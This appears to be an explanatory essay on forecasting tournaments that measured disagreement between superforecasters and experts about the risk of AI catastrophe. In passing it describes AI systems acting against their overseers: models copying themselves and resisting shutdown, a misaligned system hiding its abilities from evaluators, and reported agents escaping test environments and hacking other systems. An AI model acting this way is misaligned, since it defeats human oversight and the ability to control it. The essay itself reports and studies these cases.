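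Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers were soon known. People who tried to match a group of superforecasters did about as well as people whose pay depended on the actual outcome, and both did better than people with no incentive. But the method only works if the group is roughly right, because if its members all share a mistake, the person who predicts that mistake gets the top score.

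The participants who scored best on this measure were less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent, and among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) it was 0.24 percent. Hadshar advises caution because superforecasters scored higher by being better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply have known what their friends would say.

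### How far the forecasts moved

The organizers defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI, before discussion | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI, after discussion | 0.38% | 3% |
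| Catastrophe from AI, after discussion | 2.13% | 12% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median extinction forecasts fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The experts' median was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimate. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which by itself would have widened the gap.

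By Bayes' rule, the superforecasters would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to move from 0.5 percent to the experts' 6 percent. After four months of discussion, they had instead moved away from the experts' figure, by about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would have moved them.

It isn't clear that discussion changed even the experts' minds. Karger pointed out that they may have been reacting to news about AI safety. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts leave, the median falls without anyone changing their mind. Karger agreed that the dropouts made the changes hard to interpret, though he thought the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much.

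Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had changed the other's views much. The researchers thought this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less puzzling if participants had been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. In support, the researchers found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

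The second finding suggests some bias. The first has a more innocent explanation, because most worried people expect the danger to come from systems far more capable than those of 2022. Someone with that view should make fairly ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

### What the arguments were like

Some of the discussions were about the burden of proof, although nobody called it that. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and so not evidence. The two kept arguing without progress because they disagreed about what would meet the burden.

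Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried than most, described another example in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Skeptics remembered technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than people predicted, so they presumed that whoever forecasts the biggest effects from a new technology is usually wrong. Many also suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

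McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes. He referred them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey changed his own mind most about a different risk. After somebody mentioned alien invasion, he raised his estimate of the probability of extinction by non-human causes from 0.01 percent to 2 percent, a 200-fold increase that few people would consider progress towards the truth.

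Discussion probably made at least one forecast less accurate. McCluskey reports that the AI experts cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million, which brought them much closer to the superforecasters. For 2024, the experts' final forecast was $65 million and the superforecasters' was $35 million. Karger said in September 2024 that both would be too low. Very few experts answered optional questions like this one (only two answered a similar question about computing power), so the change may reflect one or two people. Still, it is a reason not to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy.

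The two groups disagreed less about AI's capabilities than about its consequences. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster in 2060. But the experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent.

The two groups were even closer on what to do. The organizers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, before and after the tournament. The superforecasters did so even though they thought extinction from AI very unlikely, presumably because so little money was going to reducing that risk. Someone can therefore persuade others to spend more on AI risk without persuading them that the risk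 is large.

### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025 the organizers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (they presumably now counted each date as a separate question). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the results. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

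| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
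| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had also bet on its result. The superforecasters gave what happened about a 1 in 43 chance, and the experts gave it about 1 in 12.

Superforecasters had made this mistake before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a test that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated AI's benchmark scores by the widest margin of any group. Machine learning researchers also underestimated the scores, but their forecasts had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters' had not.

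On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their advantage on AI could therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect a lot of new technology.

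The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One rule forecast no change, and the other extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

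These results support using a simple rule as the default and requiring a reason to depart from it. They don't show that the no-change rule suits AI. That rule scored well across a mix of subjects, but it would have missed every benchmark gain in the table, just as it has failed to predict the changes in METR's time horizons.

### What a good record is worth

The superforecasters' record gave skeptics a simple argument. Superforecasters have forecast better than others in the past, and they put the risk of extinction from AI at well under 1 percent, so anyone who thinks the risk is higher has to explain why the superforecasters are wrong.

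The argument works only if skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI, and on the four AI results it apparently didn't. For someone who starts out undecided about which group understands AI progress better, the Olympiad result alone makes the odds 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favor. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1, but the results weren't independent, because faster general progress than either group expected would explain all of them. The fair figure is well below 65 to 1, but it still favors the experts.

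These results don't shift the burden of proof on extinction to the skeptics. The experts gave only about a one-in-four chance to what happened, so their own record on AI isn't impressive. The questions were also about what AI can do, while much of the disagreement about extinction is about what happens once AI has those capabilities.

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on the long-run risks, and every correlation was close to zero. Neither side can therefore use its short-run record to make the other prove its case.

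The lack of correlation is fairly weak evidence. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for a good part of anyone's score, which hides modest correlations. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued on theoretical grounds that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is a poor guide to their skill at estimating very small probabilities. Nothing in the tournament so far suggests they were wrong.

This is a practical problem for people who need a number. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to study whether faster science is worth the added danger, and its answer depends heavily on which group one believes. Karger advises people in this position to run the calculation with both groups' figures. If both lead to the same decision, nobody has to settle which group deserves more trust. If they don't, the person deciding should be less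 confident. He adds that the truth may not lie between the two groups' figures.

### Objections to the tournament

Several participants thought the experts lacked sufficient expertise. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Karger accepts that the experts were a convenience sample of people willing to spend months on the project, and says he would recruit more systematically another time. But he doubts that this inflated the experts' estimates much, because earlier surveys had produced similar ones. The superforecasters were also self-selected, and three declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those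 who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

Others blamed the format. Participants argued in written comments on a website, often with teammates they knew only by username, and one recalled usually waiting more than a week for a reply. Another had wanted to set up calls, saying they had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds. McCluskey thought 59 questions were too many for the discussion to cover well, and that the discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Karger largely agrees. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

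He is less willing to accept that participants didn't take AI seriously enough. He read many of the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. But he points out that critics can always say participants should have thought for longer, and he believes this tournament got more effort out of experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. In 2023 the institute ran a follow-up on AI alone that took participants much deeper into the subject, and the two sides still barely converged.

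A more basic problem is that people may not know what they mean by a small probability. The organizers asked several hundred members of the public the same questions. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent, between the estimates of the two groups in the tournament. The organizers then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

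When the organizers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained, so they may only have meant "very unlikely". An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and on experts, who mostly had settled views. That's plausible, but as of 2024 nobody had tested it. The size of the effect matters for the argument from high stakes, because 2 percent is well above a threshold of 0.1 percent and 1 in 30 million is far below it.

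Finally, the forecasts are old. Participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar makes the date clear, and the institute said it planned further rounds, but people still quote 0.38 percent as what superforecasters think.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, but said 1 percent when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The experts went from 2 percent to 6 percent. So if recent progress has convinced a superforecaster that such systems are coming, the group's own reasoning implies that this forecaster should now be several times more worried than in 2022, though still much less worried than the experts.

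### What 2030 can settle

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. They include when the first publicly known advanced AI appears, how much US companies spend on computing research, what share of adults in rich countries are in the labor force, and what share of the US economy comes from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, the climate technologies that forecasters misjudged, nuclear weapons and public health emergencies. The results will show whether people who forecast well over eight years have different long-run views from those who don't.

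One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he says nothing clear, a panel of experts will judge what he would have said. The superforecasters put the chance of a yes at 1 percent, and the tournament's experts put it at 9 percent. A yes would therefore favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, while the ratio for a no would be only about 1.1 (99 to 91) in the superforecasters' favor, which is almost no evidence for their view.

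## An adversarial collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters

Critics of the 2022 tournament could say that its two sides never argued properly. The Forecasting Research Institute tested that complaint in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project in which opponents agree on what evidence would test their dispute.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

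The project ran for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century and questioned AI risk experts in three sessions. Everyone argued on a moderated forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes.

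The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of catastrophe | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
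| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent while their mean fell, so as a group they hardly moved. By Bayes' rule, the rise in the median corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The median skeptic would have needed a ratio of about 250 to reach 20 percent.

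Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three cited policy. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to pay attention. One of the three halved their forecast from 60 to 30 percent partly for that reason. A fourth had learned that early humans' record of driving related species extinct was less bleak than expected. Only the fifth clearly credited the project's discussions, which had made them give more weight to AI taking over without killing everyone. The sixth gave no reason.

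Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic doubled a forecast only because most people's were higher. Another had a better reason for raising theirs tenfold. They had told someone on a call that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and then realized that if they expected to raise it later, it was already too low.

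The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news that spring without taking part, so nobody can tell how much of the small convergence came from the debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. In the subtitle, they replaced the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration with its "limits".

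### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. Scott Alexander had suspected the same of the tournament, because he thought many participants had barely encountered the arguments for extinction risk before.

To check, the organizers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar answers. Both said the skeptics thought that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They also agreed that the concerned group thought that progress was fast, that companies had reasons to be careless, and that nobody knew how to solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

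Skeptics were much more likely than concerned forecasters to list precaution among the best arguments for concern. This is the argument that people should be careful about a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely, and a skeptic can accept it without raising their forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as "moderate" evidence against the idea that the groups misunderstood each other in its summary of the project, but as strong evidence in the full report's conclusion. Moderate seems right, because people can recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants on both sides complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, it's now hard to maintain that the skeptics would change their minds if someone just explained the case for concern to them.

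### Measuring what would change a forecast

Perhaps the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case their views would converge as those years passed. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. All but one were about events by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From those answers, the staff calculated how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

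They then scored the questions in two ways. The first, *value of information* (VOI), is how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. A question has a high VOI if the answer would change the forecast a lot and the person is unsure what it will be. A question about a startling event has a low VOI if the person is almost certain the event won't happen.

The exact version uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. VOI is how much a person can expect that score to improve from learning the answer. The largest possible gain would come from learning whether the catastrophe will happen, so the researchers also expressed each VOI as a share of that gain.

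*Value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much two people should expect the answer to a question to change their disagreement. It is positive if they should expect to disagree less, and negative if more.

### Blake and Yael

The question expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The researchers illustrated this with a skeptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael, whose disagreement was expected to narrow by a typical amount.

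| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To calculate an expected gap, the researchers needed one probability for the event that both people share. They took the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 31.5 to 68.5, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which is a probability of 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then:

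**0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = about 21.7 points**

Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, and rounding can't explain the difference. They measured disagreement as the difference between two people's probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between their odds. By that measure, the expected disagreement falls from 0.493 to 0.466, or by a little over 5 percent. Taking 5.35 percent off 22.7 gives 21.48, so they seem to have applied the percentage reduction in that measure to the gap in percentage points. The gap in percentage points shrinks by about 1.0, or 4.6 percent. Either way, the best question they found would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement.

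A good crux doesn't have to make both sides meet in the middle, though people often imagine that it does. Here, if evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael becomes much more worried, Blake hardly moves, and the gap between them grows to 30 points. If evaluators don't find them, the gap narrows, because Yael becomes a little less worried after years without the expected danger signs. Blake and Yael both think the second outcome is more likely, so it has more weight in the average gap.

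Yael's two possible forecasts average out to the current forecast of 22.9 percent, because anyone who expects the answer to lower their forecast should lower it today. The expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points if Yael is right about how likely the finding is, and falls to 20.9 if Blake is right. The predicted narrowing comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's lower estimate of the chance that evaluators will find anything.

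By the researchers' formula, the question's VOI is 1.35 percent of an oracle's for Yael and about 0.01 percent for Blake. Blake explained that evaluators might report such abilities after pressing a model to show them, which would be little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

Other participants would change their forecasts in opposite directions in response to the same finding. Kim, a skeptic, would go from 0.02 percent to 5 percent, reasoning that an AI able to spread and hide like a virus would be extremely dangerous even if most AI systems were safe. Ume, from the concerned group, would drop from 60 percent to 3 percent, reasoning that a misaligned system powerful enough to pass would be unlikely to reveal its abilities to its testers, so a system that openly demonstrated them would probably be aligned.

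### A question that would drive people apart

Another question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. A yes seems like it should narrow the disagreement, because the concerned group trusts these researchers and would lower its own estimates too.

Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30 percent and gave the researchers a 20 percent chance of changing their minds. Riley's estimate of the risk would fall to 15 percent if they did and rise to about 34 percent if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.0000001 percent and would keep that estimate in either case. Claire gave the researchers only a 1 percent chance of changing their minds.

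The method combines their estimates into a chance of about 5 percent. The researchers will then probably stay worried, Riley will probably become a little more worried, and the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33. The researchers' continued concern can't bring a skeptic who ignores them closer, but someone who trusts them will take it as bad news.

### What each side was waiting for

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Slightly different sets of people answered each one, so the figures in a row don't always fit together exactly.

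| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Chance of event: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find the autonomous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
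| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

Each group's most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the median skeptic, a change among superforecasters was 1.15 percent as informative as an oracle, and a change among alignment researchers was not informative at all. For the median concerned participant, the figures were 0.43 percent for superforecasters and 2.43 percent for alignment researchers. Participants probably expected to be persuaded by whatever had changed the minds of people whose judgment they trust, not simply to copy them.

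Learning the answers to several popular questions wouldn't change the forecast of catastrophe made by the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4 percent a year, whether AI would write published review articles and popular apps, and whether the government would require testing before release. So a good deal of the public argument about AI is over questions like these, which wouldn't move either side.

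Individuals did better with their own favorite questions. For at least half of each group, some question was 5 to 10 percent as informative as an oracle. But someone with a very low forecast can't expect a single event to be much more informative than that. A person who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently believe there is more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because that chance alone would make the current forecast higher than 0.1 percent.

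### Whether people will update as they said

All of this depends on people knowing how they would react to events, and there is little evidence that they do. The concerned group said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but within weeks three of them had cited policy as a reason for lowering their forecasts.

Answers also changed with more thought. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe if this happened was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent, below their initial forecast, when they spent an hour. One of them said 90 percent and another said 6 percent. Logical inconsistency was less of a problem, and the researchers had to discard only 13 of 647 sets of answers because of it.

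The ranking of questions is also fragile because each group had only 11 people. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the participants, a few of the top questions kept their rankings, but among the skeptics the order of most of the others was largely noise. The report also gives two different figures for what the median skeptic would believe after a positive finding on the evaluator question, 1 percent in one place and 0.25 percent in another.

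### The questions in late 2026

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but the mathematics question looks settled. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis qualifies on either list, as one of David Hilbert's problems of 1900 and as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, although under the rules a panel decides whether AI supplied the key pieces.

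The skeptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had, so the result counts slightly in favor of their judgment about AI progress. It should barely change the forecasts of catastrophe. The median skeptic expected the answer to be uninformative about catastrophe, and the median concerned participant expected it to be 0.29 percent as informative as an oracle. The proof therefore gives the skeptics little reason to concede, since they were skeptical about catastrophe.

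The questions about autonomous behavior matter more. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. The question about disabling a costly AI lists autonomous hacking as a power-seeking behavior, but it also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the system. The evaluator question requires a finding that models have all three abilities, so an escape alone doesn't settle it.

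These incidents are still the kind of evidence skeptics said they wanted, since they had asked for demonstrations instead of theory. But by their own 2023 figures, skeptics need not change their estimates much, because the median skeptic would put the risk at only 0.2 percent if developers did try to disable such a system.

Investment has grown enormously since 2021. A fall to a quarter of its 2021 level would have reassured the concerned group, lowering their median forecast to 10 percent.

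### Looking for better questions

These cruxes may have been weak because of the people who chose them. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more laborious method, interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person which plausible events would most change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100. Each interview produced a tree, in which one event made later events more or less likely. The team turned the results into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their own estimates.

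For comparison, they took the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones.

The best of these questions described AI causing many deaths, followed by an ineffective response, and was worth 6.3 percent of an oracle on average. The next best covered AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1 percent of a country's population for over a year or keeping 5 percent of voters from taking part in a national election. The best question from the websites was worth 0.28 percent.

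The superforecasters who judged the questions were relatively skeptical, and they were only predicting what they would learn. Websites also choose questions because they matter in their own right, rather than to find signs of extinction. Still, the comparison is a good reason to ask people what would change their minds before deciding what to measure. But it gives little reason to hope that one event will settle the dispute, because even the best question left more than 90 percent of the uncertainty.

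As in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts gave more weight to whether anyone had solved alignment. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed only worried experts and used only relatively skeptical superforecasters, so they couldn't tell whether this difference came from the groups' training or their opinions about the risk.

### Agreement over a thousand years

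The third explanation was that the groups expected different things in the long run. One participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period, and the two sides' answers were much closer.

For this survey, severe harm meant that AI caused human extinction, cut the population to less than half its 2023 level, or made life miserable for much of the world. Life counted as miserable if people's average rating of their own lives in the median country fell below 4 out of 10, from about 5.7 at the time.

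| When severe harm first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group puts the chance of severe harm at 40 percent and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. Medians needn't add up, though, and the skeptics' figures for the three periods total nearly 40 percent, so the groups may be even closer than the headline suggests.

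The wider definition of harm accounts for much of the narrowing between the two groups' forecasts, although Rosenberg and colleagues stress the longer period. The concerned group's median was more than 160 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times as high for severe harm by the same date. Including the following nine centuries removes most of the remaining gap.

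The two groups also agreed that AI would probably become very capable. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88 percent chance. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

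The skeptics gave several reasons for this long delay. They thought that power over the physical world would require robots, which would take longer to develop than mental skills, and that some important tasks would be hard to automate, as parts of driving had been. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would build such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put that chance at 4 percent. Its members replied that an AI could work through people and computer systems without robots, and that AI would speed up its own development.

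Agreement about economic growth wouldn't have settled the dispute about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, against 2 percent from the skeptics. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would indicate greater danger, eight thought it would indicate less, and four thought it made no difference. Within the concerned group, Vincent took it as evidence that AI was powerful enough to do harm, while Stella took it as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI, since the question excluded production by AI outside human control.

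Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, so the 30 and 40 percent deserve little trust as numbers. They are more useful for showing where the burden of proof lies. A person who gives severe harm a 30 percent chance doesn't find it extraordinary that AI could go very badly, only that it could kill almost everyone within a human lifetime. A commenter on the institute's summary broadly shared the concerned group's estimates for extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely, and so found the project's focus on extinction misleading.

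### Which claims are extraordinary

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The evidence for this comes from what participants wrote and said, so it is less firm than the forecasts, but this explanation accounts for the forecasts best.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, given that humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would keep surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

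Each side supported its view with a reference class. Blake listed earlier alarms that had come to nothing, including the population bomb, the panic over Halley's Comet and the Y2K computer bug. The concerned group pointed to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

Neither comparison is as strong as it looks. Survivors will always find that every past prediction of their extinction was wrong, so a perfect record of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. The mammoth comparison is limited because people design AI systems, can test them and can choose whether to deploy them, while mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them.

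The concerned group's median forecast of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is also hard to reconcile with the idea that survival is the extraordinary claim, since it makes survival four times as likely as catastrophe. A few of the group, such as Teshi at around 60 percent, treated catastrophe as the normal outcome, but most claimed only that a 20 percent risk doesn't need extraordinary evidence when people are trying to build something they may be unable to control.

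A video call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, came close to the central disagreement. Blake doubted that present safeguards were good enough and wasn't sure that anyone would invent better ones in time, yet put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how these views were consistent. Blake thought the world was so complex that events would probably follow none of the paths theorists had described. Wesley asked why nearly all the unforeseen paths should be good ones, pointing out that if you rearranged the atoms in the universe at random, hardly any arrangement would contain living humans. Just before time ran out, the moderator suggested that they disagreed about whether to expect things to be fine or bad by default.

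Wesley was right to ask the question, because uncertainty favors neither safety nor danger. Complexity alone can't justify an estimate as low as one in a thousand. Blake's estimate also depended on the premise that people would notice the danger and act to protect themselves. That premise can be tested against evidence of how governments and companies respond to warnings, and the two would have done better to argue about it directly. The comparison with random atoms is no better as a starting point, because the future begins from a world with eight billion people who want to stay alive.

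The groups also distrusted each other's kind of evidence. The skeptics thought long theoretical arguments were usually wrong about the future, however sensible they sounded, and wanted to see real systems doing dangerous things. The concerned group thought base rates were little use for something unprecedented, and gave more weight to theory. Both groups gave a 5 percent chance to a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2 percent and leave the skeptics' unchanged, which is consistent with the skeptics never having been persuaded by the theoretical problem.

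The two groups treated each other's authorities in the same way. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about the alignment researchers said it would make no difference if those researchers changed their minds. Gus, one of the skeptics, said the researchers seemed to think very differently and didn't persuade Gus now, so the effect would depend on why they had changed their minds.

As a result, each side asked for evidence the other couldn't easily supply. The skeptics wanted a demonstration, which might come only once the danger was close. The concerned group wanted a reason to believe a much more capable system would be safe, and long experience with weaker systems doesn't provide one. Both requests are reasonable, but meeting one does little to meet the other.

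Nobody knows why people come to prefer one kind of evidence over another, though Rosenberg and colleagues mention training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. The skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences, but no one measured either trait. The organizers had also chosen the groups for their disagreement and drawn many of the concerned participants from one network, so a different 22 people might have divided in other ways.

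The two groups disagreed even less about what to do. Gus regarded a 1 percent risk as high. Blake thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity, because both were "too damn high". The two groups could therefore have argued about the probability for years without disagreeing about policy.

### What the method has achieved in psychology

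Psychologists have used adversarial collaboration for decades, with better results. In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite findings on whether people work harder towards goals they helped set. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed joint experiments and traced most of the difference to the instructions. Erez had only told people their goals, while Latham had also given reasons to accept them.

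A more recent case concerned money and happiness. Daniel Kahneman, who did much to promote the method, had found with Angus Deaton that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and reported in 2023 that happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only for an unhappy minority.

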